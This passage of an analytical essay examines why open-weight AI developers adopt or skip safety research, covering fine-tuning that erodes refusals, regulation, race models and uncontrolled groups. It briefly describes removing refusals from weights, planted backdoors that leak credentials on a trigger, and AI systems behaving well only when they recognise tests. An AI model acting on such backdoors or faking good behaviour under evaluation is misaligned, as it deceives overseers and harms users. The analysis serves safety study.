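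A month before release, about 50 outside engineers and experts from 15 organisations also tried the weights to see whether they were ready for use. One organisation, OnPrem.ai, traced a fault that let the larger model invent the results of tool calls. A small laboratory can stage a release this way without a large testing department, although these organisations were mainly checking that the models worked rather than looking for dangerous abilities.

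Ai2 and EleutherAI produce safety research as well as using it. Ai2 published a guard classifier called WildGuard in 2024, and EleutherAI helped pretrain the filtered models in the biology experiment. Those were research models, so they show that a non-profit can filter its data, but not that non-profits do it routinely. Three well-known laboratories are also unlikely to be typical of small groups, since a group that publishes a long technical report is more likely than most to have read other groups' reports.

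### A start-up that reports no safety training

Prime Intellect is a start-up that trains open models and sells the computing power and software it uses to train them. Its paper *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the first reinforcement learning run for a 32-billion-parameter model on computers spread around the world. The company went back to a single cluster for its next model.

That model, INTELLECT-3, has 106 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 team members and describes two months of work on 512 H200 GPUs. If every GPU ran continuously, the total would be about 740,000 GPU-hours, or $2.2 million at the same price.

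The report's table of fine-tuning data has nine entries, covering mathematics, programming, science, tool use, general chat and following instructions, but no safety dataset. All six benchmarks in the main results table test reasoning or knowledge, including competition mathematics, so a customer can't learn from them how often the model helps with a phishing campaign.

The company also started from the base version of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, before Z.ai had turned it into an assistant, so INTELLECT-3 did not inherit any refusal training Z.ai gave the finished assistant. INTELLECT-3 may still refuse some requests, since much of its fine-tuning data came from DeepSeek-R1 and it could have learned some of that model's behavior, but these results don't show how much.

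Prime Intellect did take precautions when running code. During training, the company ran programs written by the model to check them, using more than 4,000 sandboxes at once. A sandbox isolates a program from the rest of the machine, and the company could also restrict its network access. These precautions protect the company's own computers, so it had an obvious reason to pay for them, whereas any harm from a released model would fall mostly on strangers.

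Cost probably doesn't explain the missing safety training, since fine-tuning on a free dataset such as STAR-1 would have cost very little compared with two months on 512 GPUs. More likely, Prime Intellect left it out because it was competing on reasoning and showing what its training software could do. Its choices may also affect other developers. Intel Capital, an investor in the company, says it has more than 6,000 customers, and they can use the same software to train their own models.

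### The case against built-in refusals

Nous Research deliberately leaves most refusals out of its models. In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) contrast their model with closed commercial ones that may refuse on moral grounds, and write that for Hermes "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime". The company calls this approach neutral alignment and kept it for the Hermes 4 models, released in 2025.

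This is clearly a choice. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists only nine authors, but they generated or collected about 5 million training examples and used nearly 89,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200s. At $3 an hour that would cost about $270,000, and these newer chips probably cost more. The 1,000 examples in STAR-1 would have made up 0.02 per cent of the data.

There are good arguments for the company's position. A language model is a general tool, and its user usually knows much more than it does about the purpose of a request. A crime novelist and a burglar may ask the same question about locks. When the model refuses, its developer, which has never met the user, makes a moral decision for them, often under unpublished rules. Refusals also obstruct legitimate work, as Hugging Face discovered. Because people can remove refusals from open-weight models, they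 may inconvenience honest users more than determined criminals. A business that wants limits can add a guard with its own policy.

The main weakness of this argument is that the user is often not the person who gets hurt. An adult can reasonably decide to read an offensive story, but the target of a scam has not agreed to anything. The user may also be a teenager on an app whose developer never installed a guard. Default refusals can also prevent some harm because some people with a passing bad idea won't bother to remove them, even though doing so has become easy.

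Nous Research's own test, RefusalBench, mostly scores models higher for answering requests that other models refuse, but in three categories, including harm to children, it scores them higher for refusing. The company and its critics therefore agree that a model should refuse some requests, but disagree about how many. Nous Research has the stronger argument on fiction, politics and bad taste. Its case is much weaker on weapons and fraud, where the user's consent does not protect the victims.

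Apertus partly addresses the complaint about hidden rules. Its charter and alignment recipe are public, so a business that dislikes a principle can see what to change and retrain the model. Retraining takes more skill than downloading Hermes, but it lets a business change the rules without giving up refusals altogether.

### What model cards record

Most people who modify models never write a technical report. At best they fill in a model card, a page published with a model that describes how it was made and what it is for. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Uploaders filled in the training section most consistently. Fewer than one in five cards had anything in the limitations section, and the same was true of the evaluation section.

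These figures are at best a rough guide to what people do now. The study covered all kinds of models, including many that cannot hold a conversation and whose developers have little reason to discuss misuse, and Hugging Face has grown enormously since. Casper and colleagues' more recent survey does not help show what hobbyists do. A count limited to recently fine-tuned chat models would be more useful.

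Even a good count of model cards with safety sections would not show whether these developers use safety research. Someone may test a model carefully and leave the card blank, or copy the original developer's safety section onto a modified version that behaves differently. Copying is worse because readers may trust results that no longer apply.

A survey of a few hundred small developers could show which papers and guides they read, whether they tested their last model for harmful answers, and what made them give up on a method. There does not appear to be a large survey of this kind. Without one, it is hard to say whether most people who fine-tune models have rejected safety research or never heard of it. Better tools might help people who have never heard of it a great deal, but would do little for those who have rejected it.

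### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on thousands of customer questions paired with helpful answers. The examples are harmless but include no refusals, so training makes helpful answers to those questions more likely without rewarding the model for continuing to decline dangerous ones. Even small changes to the weights from this training can undo part of the model's refusal training.

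Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a popular set of general instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that the models answered rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama 2 and from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models still refused most harmful requests after this training, but training on deliberately harmful examples weakened their refusals much more.

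Those models are old, but the problem has persisted. In Huang and colleagues' 2025 experiment, reasoning training more than tripled a model's share of harmful answers. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models, training data and harmful prompts all differed. But they suggest that the size of the loss varies a lot, so a developer has to test the specific model rather than rely on an average.

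A developer could run a basic test by giving the model 100 harmful prompts and reading the answers, which would take an hour or two. If training raised the model's rate of harmful answers as much as it raised Llama 2's, about 16 of the answers would be harmful, up from none or one before training. This test would miss a subtle change, but it would catch the kind of damage that Qi and colleagues found.

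The simplest published remedy is to mix several hundred safety examples into the ordinary training data, as Bianchi and colleagues did. STAR-1 offers a similar remedy for reasoning models. Both can make a model refuse innocent prompts, so the developer should test it on those as well.

Fine-tuning software, such as Prime Intellect's free program prime-rl, can run this remedy because it trains on whatever files the user supplies. But the user has to know that the safety examples are needed. Two teams give sensible reasons to choose particular training software, but safety isn't among them. The five features of prime-rl that Senghaas and colleagues highlight concern compatibility, speed and how easily others can modify the code. Teknium and colleagues chose Axolotl, another free program, for one stage of Hermes 4 because it let them conveniently select which parts of each example the model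 learned from.

Two programs are too few to judge all fine-tuning software by. Still, a default setting that offered to add safety examples, or compared refusals before and after training, could reach thousands of people who will never read Qi and colleagues' paper. Prime Intellect already runs a public library where anyone can contribute training tasks and tests, so someone could add a refusal test there without changing the main software.

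### What Microsoft and Nvidia expect of organisations

In October 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models. Their central warning, as reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, is that these organisations may have to provide safeguards that a closed model's provider would otherwise supply. The guidance divides the risks into five categories and 30 narrower types. The companies also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without making it worse at its tasks, so the loss is easy to miss.

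The two companies advise organisations to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A publisher can cryptographically sign a file, which lets users check that nobody has changed it since. If a model has no signature, the organisation should record its integrity as an unresolved risk.

They have good reason to put this first, because behavioural tests can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Researchers at the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to plant one in a small Qwen model. When they ran the model as a coding agent, it handed over a project's credentials in response to the trigger. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted another by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. A tester who did not know the trigger could easily run thousands of prompts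 without finding either backdoor.

A signature proves only who published a file and that it arrived unchanged. It would still be valid if the publisher had accidentally weakened the model's refusals before signing. Fine-tuning a signed model produces a new file, which the original signature doesn't cover. A careful small developer would check the signature on the model it downloads, retest the model after training, and sign the new version before sharing it.

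Microsoft and Nvidia also want organisations to keep monitoring deployed models for new variants, changes to the sites that distribute them, new kinds of misuse and newly reported flaws. They recommend controls that an organisation can update quickly, including filters on prompts and answers, limits on access and the rate of requests, and human oversight. A bank can assign staff to this work. A three-person company could install a free filter and limit how many requests each customer sends, but it would struggle to keep up with every new attack.

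The two companies have an interest in showing that businesses can use open models safely. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and both companies signed an industry letter supporting open-weight AI in July 2026, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Their advice is still sound, and their interest may help it spread, because a business is more likely to follow safety guidance from its suppliers than to look for academic papers. Suppliers have much less influence on a hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned model for strangers to download.

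## What makes a developer adopt or ignore it?

A developer has good reason to adopt a safeguard if customers ask for it, the law requires it, or an accident would hurt the developer too. Many developers have none of these reasons, because they would be paying for a safeguard that protects only other people.

### Harm, customers and reputation

Suppose a safety test costs $10,000 and would prevent $100,000 of expected harm. If the developer would bear only 5 per cent of that harm, through lost customers or lawsuits, the test saves it $5,000. A company that considers only its own money will skip the test, even though the total harm prevented is ten times the test's price. The developer's share of the harm is probably fairly large for a bank whose chatbot advises its own customers, but it is close to zero for someone who uploads an altered model under a false name.

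*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a common way to think about how developers choose safety measures. A developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety, and picks the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. If so, published research helps by reducing how much usefulness safeguards take away. Redwood cautions that developers do not always choose this way. Prime Intellect could have added a free safety dataset to INTELLECT-3 at almost no cost, but the model's report lists no such dataset.

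Reputation can make up for some of the missing incentive. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that split a market in proportion to their speed. A team that ignores safety moves faster, but customers may find out and drop its product. If ignoring safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, its share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Leaving aside the cost of safeguards, ignoring safety is no longer profitable once the chance of exposure exceeds one in six, the point at which the team's expected share is back to 50 per cent (0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5).

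Anyone can test an open-weight model, so weak safeguards are likely to be exposed. But exposure only hurts the developer if customers care. Many people used GLM-5.3 despite its apparently weak safeguards, and Nous Research treats few refusals as a selling point.

Competition gives developers a reason to ignore safety research, especially when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race game with a safe and an unsafe option. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were losing, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. A game is weak evidence about companies. But open-weight developers trail closed ones by months, so if the result applies to companies, they are more tempted than the leaders to take unsafe options.

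### What the law requires, and of whom

The EU's AI Act gives four basic duties to developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU. They must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An open-source exemption removes the first two duties for developers who publish the weights and basic information about the model under a free licence. None of the four duties requires a developer to test whether the model is dangerous.

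That duty starts with models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if it is open source. At the GPU speed and price assumed earlier, 10²⁵ operations cost about $21 million, so no volunteer group will reach the threshold by accident. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining Kimi K2.5 took only 58 per cent of that number of operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it judges the model capable enough.

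A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, developers can hardly monitor open weights after release, so the code encourages them to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

People who modify a model have much less to do. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would mean training on more than 5 trillion tokens. The fine-tuning run that cost 30 cents used 3 million. Someone can therefore remove every refusal with less than a millionth of the computing that would trigger these duties. The rule spares small businesses a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computing is a very poor measure of how much a modification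 weakens a model's safeguards.

The American state laws set higher thresholds. California's SB 53 covers developers who have themselves used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, which would cost about $210 million at the same price. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also targets the largest developers.

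| Developer | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight companies | Basic duties, and safety duties for their largest models | Only the largest companies |
| Non-profit and university laboratories | Basic duties, reduced by the open-source exemption | Almost certainly none |
| Small start-ups and volunteer groups | Usually none unless they pretrain a model or retrain one heavily | None |
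| Downstream developers | None as model developers unless they pass the one-third rule | None for ordinary fine-tuning |
| Uncontrolled developers | The same rules on paper, with nobody to enforce them | The same |

Downstream developers may have other duties under the AI Act if they use a model for something sensitive, such as ranking job applicants. But the law covers few of the people who remove safeguards, and it applies most fully to large companies that already employ safety staff.

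Proposals in Congress would do little to change this. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes the FRONTIER Act as a federal version of the California and New York laws, with a full licensing scheme only for companies with very large revenue and AI spending. It would also permanently override state rules. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large companies to be able to shut a model down, and effectively leaves out open weights, which nobody can recall once they are released.

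### What Hugging Face enforces

A platform can reach people these laws don't cover, because most of them want an audience. Hugging Face's content policy bans illegal material, malware, harassment and sexual content involving children, among other things, and the company scans uploads for malicious code. It also lets uploaders require users to request permission before downloading a model, but it doesn't require uploaders to test their models for safety.

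Hugging Face sometimes acts against a particular model. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from a message board notorious for racist abuse. But it lists thousands of models openly labelled "abliterated", meaning their refusals have been removed, so removing refusals does not seem to break its rules. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release, even though OpenAI had delayed the release for extra safety tests.

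A stricter platform could require a short refusal test and show the result next to the download button. That would help a start-up choose a model, but it would probably push some uploaders to other sites. A ban on altered models would also make it harder for researchers to get the ones they need for tampering evaluations.

### Who should supply the safeguards?

In July 2026 the American government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and keep customers from depending on one supplier.

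The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights after release and that others can hardly trace or reverse modified versions. They oppose a ban because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They argue that closed models are not safe by default either, since they can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and a few of them become single points of failure. Open weights, they say, let "a broad community of researchers and developers" find weaknesses and build safeguards. They want governments to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools and to avoid "premature restrictions".

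Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and pointed out that banning American businesses from using a model would not stop criminals. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and academia, would be exempt. He also supports tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against companies that train their models on large volumes of a competitor's outputs.

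Amodei disagrees with the letter about whether openness favours defenders. His example is biology, where a capable model might help somebody weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He thinks tests should settle such questions before release. He also accepts that the tests would have to be global and include China.

Each side has a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. AI Central's *Cui Bono* observes that Amodei's proposals match Anthropic's commercial position. The Next Web says Anthropic also has a direct grievance, because the White House has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, but that this does not make Anthropic's safety case wrong.

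Open weights help safety research, as the letter says. But safeguards invented after release don't work against people who choose not to install them. Amodei's tests would take place while a developer can still keep the weights private. For open weights, the tests would have to cover deliberately altered copies, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss.

A signature on the letter is also weak evidence about a company's own safety work. EleutherAI, which helped show that the effects of data filtering last, signed it, and so did Nous Research. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, points to a more demanding commitment, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched three days after the letter to develop and share open safety and security tools. Google and OpenAI backed the letter but did not join the alliance.

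Some disagree that security should come first. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers government restrictions on open models a greater danger at present than the models themselves. Özcan and her colleagues want a compromise, with stricter conditions for more capable models and perhaps weights that only verified users can download.

### Two models of a race

Governments that subsidise safety research or demand more of it presumably expect it to lower the risk. Whether it does depends partly on how competitors respond, which economists and philosophers have studied with simple mathematical models.

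*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

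Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

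If this is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, they choose s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the risk is 80 per cent.

In the model, if research halves the speed that a team loses through safety, the team with the highest c − s/2 wins. This ranks the teams in the same order as 2c − s, so halving the loss has the same effect as doubling μ. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams with e = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

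| What each team knows | Risk at first (μ = 1) | Risk when safety costs half as much (μ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

Safety measures that take fewer resources lower the risk in every row. Knowledge about capabilities tends to raise it, because a team that sees a rival close behind has more reason to skimp on safety, though Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions when enmity between teams is low.

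The assumption that the best score always wins is unrealistic, since research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax it for a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is

$$P(1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}$$

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning when m = 5 and 98 per cent when m = 20.

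More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners gives a better chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer than private knowledge does, unless the race is highly decisive. A state that can see it is far behind may stop competing, while one that only suspects it is behind may take risks. They cite the missile race of the 1950s, when Soviet boasts convinced the United States that it was behind, so it built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

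One extension of the race model fits open-weight AI better than the basic version does, because a company that never catches up with the frontier can still publish a dangerous model. In this extension, the loser can also cause a disaster, and both sides invest less in safety since each gets less of the benefit of its own care.

Subsidies can also backfire. The open letter asks governments to give start-ups more access to computing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that the effect of cheaper computing on safety depends on whether it improves performance or safety faster. Subsidising a much more careful developer often helps, but subsidising a somewhat more careful one can make things worse by intensifying the race.

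These models describe a contest for a single large prize, and most people who fine-tune a chatbot are not in such a contest. The models also assume a fixed set of participants. Teams in Armstrong's model cannot choose to stay out, and Emery-Xu and colleagues list fixed entry and budgets as a limitation of their own work. But a real developer may hold back because a project looks too dangerous, then go ahead once someone has made it safer.

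### When safer methods encourage people to go ahead

A hypothetical group has a 0.2 probability of going ahead with a risky project and, if it does, a 0.3 probability of causing an accident. The total probability of an accident is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Safety research then cuts the probability of an accident if the project goes ahead to 0.2. The group finds the project more acceptable, so its probability of going ahead rises to 0.4. The total is now 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the research has made an accident more likely.

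Write p for the probability of going ahead and a for the probability of an accident if the group does, with 0 for before the research and 1 for after. The total rises if p₁a₁ is greater than p₀a₀, or

$$\frac{p_1}{p_0} > \frac{a_0}{a_1}$$

In the example a₀/a₁ is 1.5, so the group breaks even at p₁ = 0.3. The more a method reduces accidents, the more the group's willingness must rise to cancel the benefit. If a method cut accidents by a tenth, an 11 per cent rise in willingness would cancel it. If it cut them by nine tenths, willingness would have to rise tenfold, which is impossible for this group because its probability of going ahead would exceed 1. If research pushed a below 0.06, the total would fall even if the group became certain to go ahead.

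The total also leaves out the benefits: the chance that the group completes its project without an accident rises from 0.14 to 0.32. That could easily justify two more accidents per hundred if an accident means an embarrassing chatbot, but not if it means a pandemic.

Theorists have found the same effect, called risk compensation, in more detailed models. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, concludes that when competitors are avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may reduce risk by less than expected or even increase it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep racing when the risk is low but not when it is high.

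Evidence from outside AI is less worrying. The idea became popular in research on road safety, where it predicts that people wearing seat belts or helmets will drive more recklessly. According to Slate's *The insidious idea about “safety” that keeps putting us in danger*, tests usually give ambiguous results or contradict it. But drivers are a poor guide to how companies behave, since a company may weigh a release for weeks and has competitors to consider.

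Risk compensation in AI also requires developers who are holding back out of caution. A reader commenting on *Notes on risk compensation* doubts that many are, and argues that safety work has no such side effect if everyone is going at full speed anyway. But OpenAI delayed gpt-oss and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, so some open-weight companies do hold back at least briefly. In both cases safety work came before the release, but neither case shows that the work raised the total risk, because nobody knows whether the companies would have released the models without it.

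No study appears to have measured how much a safety result changes a developer's willingness to proceed. Researchers could look at whether companies release models earlier or drop restrictions after a new safeguard becomes available, although better models and commercial pressure would make the safeguard's effect hard to isolate. For now, the effect is most plausible for cautious companies with a dangerous model and a modest improvement in safety. It is least plausible for a developer who would proceed whatever the danger. If that developer uses a safer method, it can only lower the total risk.

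## Would it help if an uncontrolled group built a dangerous system?

A developer who would go ahead whatever the danger may still want to control the finished system. If so, published safety research might prevent a disaster that no law or platform could. That hope rests on five premises:

1. An uncontrolled group may one day build an AI system able to cause a catastrophe.
2. The group would not want to lose control of it.
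3. The methods the group needs would be public.
4. The group could apply them correctly and in time.
5. The methods would work on such a capable system.

If the group does build the system, the research averts the catastrophe only if all the other premises hold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misuse by malicious people from a possibly irreversible loss of human control. The hopeful argument is about loss of control and offers little against deliberate misuse.

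### What a dangerous system would cost

At the GPU speed and price assumed earlier, pretraining Kimi K2.5 would cost about $12 million, compared with about $210 million for a model at the California and New York threshold. Both figures leave out staff, data and failed runs, so the full costs would be higher, and few uncontrolled groups could pay for either model.

Costs fall as chips and training methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by two thirds every year. The $210 million model would then cost $23 million after two years and less than $1 million after five. If the cost only halved each year, it would take nearly eight years to fall that far. By then the leading companies would have more capable models, but the group's model could still be dangerous.

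Modifying open weights is a cheaper route. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on another company's base model, and Z.ai made GLM-5.3 without pretraining a new one. So the blogger Scott Alexander went too far when he wrote, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), that outsiders can use an open-weight model but not improve on it. But he is right that a volunteer can't turn downloaded weights into the world's most capable system.

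A small group might also get there through a new idea. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) includes a simple model of this, in which a team needs k key ideas and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. The chance that n researchers find all of them within y years is

$$P = \left(1 - e^{-rny}\right)^k$$

The table takes r as 0.1 and y as one year.

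| Ideas still missing | One researcher succeeds | Ten researchers succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.0008% | 10% |
| One | 9.5% | 63% |

If five ideas are missing, the larger team is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed, but only about seven times as likely once other people have published four of them. Openness about algorithms therefore helps small groups most when computing is plentiful and only an insight is missing, but favours whoever can buy the most computing when it is scarce. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, and he did not know whether computing or insights would turn out to be scarcer. Judging by what companies now spend on computing, it is still scarce.

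*Foom & Doom 1*, an essay by the researcher Steven Byrnes, describes the extreme case, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or months. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that "could have happened" many years earlier. His counterexamples include a new shape of baseball bat that appeared in 2025. The bat is a weak precedent for superintelligence, but his argument requires only that people sometimes overlook a good idea for a long time.

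An uncontrolled group could plausibly produce a dangerous modified model some months behind the leaders. The group is much less likely to overtake them, though nobody can rule that out.

### Careless, ideological and malicious groups

A careless group wants a working product or an impressive result and has not thought much about losing control. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), Bengio explains how such a group could cause a disaster by accident. An AI system pursuing a goal people set may adopt intermediate goals that nobody intended. In one example, a military system built to destroy an enemy's computer networks comes to treat people as obstacles. Careless developers have good reason to want a method that prevents this, but they may never look for one, so a clear warning might help them more than another training method.

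Ideological groups are harder to predict. Some, apparently including Nous Research, object to refusals but still want a model to follow instructions. A more radical group that shared this view could still use research on keeping a system under control. Other people might believe that an advanced AI should be free to choose its own aims, or even that it should replace humanity. They would oppose controlling it at all, and better methods would not change their minds.

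Safety research does not stop a malicious group, because alignment methods are meant to make a system do what its developer intends. They could make the system a more reliable weapon. If a recipe for a dangerous system became public, Bengio writes, one or a few "genocidal humans" with the skills and means would be enough. At present such people are rare and generally lack the means. Filtered pretraining data might still hinder a malicious group, but only if the group started from a model whose data someone else had filtered.

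The risk depends on how many groups can build a dangerous system, as well as on their motives. Bostrom expects a large enough pool of competitors to contain at least one that goes ahead without adequate safeguards. Suppose each group has a 2 per cent chance of being reckless, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is reckless is about 10 per cent with five groups and 87 per cent with 100. Persuading reckless groups to take care reduces this risk by a larger proportion when there are few capable groups. If published research persuaded half of the reckless ones, the chance would fall by about half with five groups, but only to 63 per cent with 100.

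### Who would get the methods

Bostrom writes that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much about other things. He is far more doubtful about publishing code and algorithms, because competitors with the same algorithms would be closer together, making it harder for the leader to slow down.

Karnofsky (2022) recognises in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* that safety knowledge is hard to separate from other knowledge about AI. He imagines a company called Magma that could build transformative AI within a year, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Magma has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. In this scenario, an international agency tracks such projects and tries to stop the dangerous ones.

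Karnofsky expects that information about avoiding misaligned AI will often overlap with information about building powerful AI. He suggests that Magma and the agency sometimes share this information with more cautious laboratories without making it public. He doesn't say how they would decide which laboratories are cautious, but an uncontrolled group would surely not qualify. Under this policy, the developer most likely to cause an accident would be among the last to get detailed help.

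Karnofsky wants some knowledge to reach everybody, including evidence about whether misaligned AI is a real risk and which alignment methods work. He also thinks that insights into where misalignment and security holes come from could lead even incautious developers to change how they train their systems. This is the best reason for optimism about uncontrolled groups, because it does not depend on their goodwill. If a group learned that its training method tends to produce systems that deceive their developers, it would want to fix the problem out of self-interest.

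An uncontrolled group would therefore probably have access to warnings and general methods, but not to everything the leaders knew. It might lack the details that make a method work on the most capable systems, because those details are also the most likely to help people build such systems.

### Applying them correctly and in time

Some safety work may have to wait until the system is nearly finished. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the system works. In a close race, a team that stops to do this may lose its lead to a less careful one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones in capability, so open-weight developers who kept up their pace could overtake even the closed companies during a six-month pause.

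A group that is already behind has no lead to lose, so in principle it could take as long as it liked, but it may want to release its model before the model is out of date.

Safety measures may also make the finished system less useful. Bostrom's example is a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A company with a large lead and plenty of computing power might accept this until it found a more efficient method. A small group with a few rented GPUs would be under much more pressure to switch the safeguards off.

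Even a patient group could apply a method badly without realising. Bostrom thinks developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its capabilities, because they get less objective feedback about safety. He hopes outside researchers will correct some of this bias, but a group that hides from regulators can hardly invite them to inspect its work. AI agents may supply some of the missing expertise, but they would be least reliable on dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

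### Would the methods work on a more capable system?

Nobody knows a method that reliably aligns systems much more capable than people. When Transformer asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio whether anyone could solve the alignment problem before transformative AI arrives, he replied, "I really don't know." An uncontrolled group could therefore follow all the published research perfectly and still lose control of its system.

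Many training methods depend on a person or another model recognising a good answer. If a system's work is too advanced for the judge to check, training can reward answers that only look good. A capable system might also behave well during tests because it recognises them, then behave differently after release.

Karnofsky dislikes talk of "solving" the alignment problem because he expects a series of alignment problems for systems with different capabilities. Some weak systems may be very easy to align. If he is right, a published result helps an uncontrolled group only if it also works on the system that group has.

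Results from one model size are more likely to carry over when the larger model has the same fault and researchers can measure it the same way. The alignment methods that Chen and colleagues' AI agents devised for small models still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Kimi K3 is 400 times larger than a 7-billion-parameter model, a gap of almost four successive 4.7-fold increases. The result is encouraging for a start-up moving to a slightly bigger model, but it is weak evidence about the largest ones.

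A trend across many model sizes is better evidence that a method will scale than one successful increase in model size. Token filtering and modular pretraining both removed knowledge more effectively as models grew, which gives some reason to expect them to work on larger models than researchers have tried. The trend could still end if a larger model learned to work out the missing facts from what remained.

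Two models of similar size can also differ internally, which is why the Apertus team had to adapt its probes. Some methods, such as Constitutional AI, may work worse on small models than on large ones. So an uncontrolled group with a small model can't assume that a leading company's results apply to their model.

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to capability, because a newer model can be more capable than an older one several times its size. For an uncontrolled group with a dangerous system, the most important threshold is the point where people can no longer check a system's work. Experiments on small models can suggest what might go wrong, but they can't show that a safety method will still work past that point.

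Alignment could turn out to be easier than this suggests. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, gave roughly even odds that things would go well even if people remained reckless, though he also thought humanity was taking far more risk than it should. His estimate covers the whole arrival of advanced AI, so it is weak evidence about one badly run project, but it is consistent with fairly ordinary methods being enough.

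### Could other people's systems contain it?

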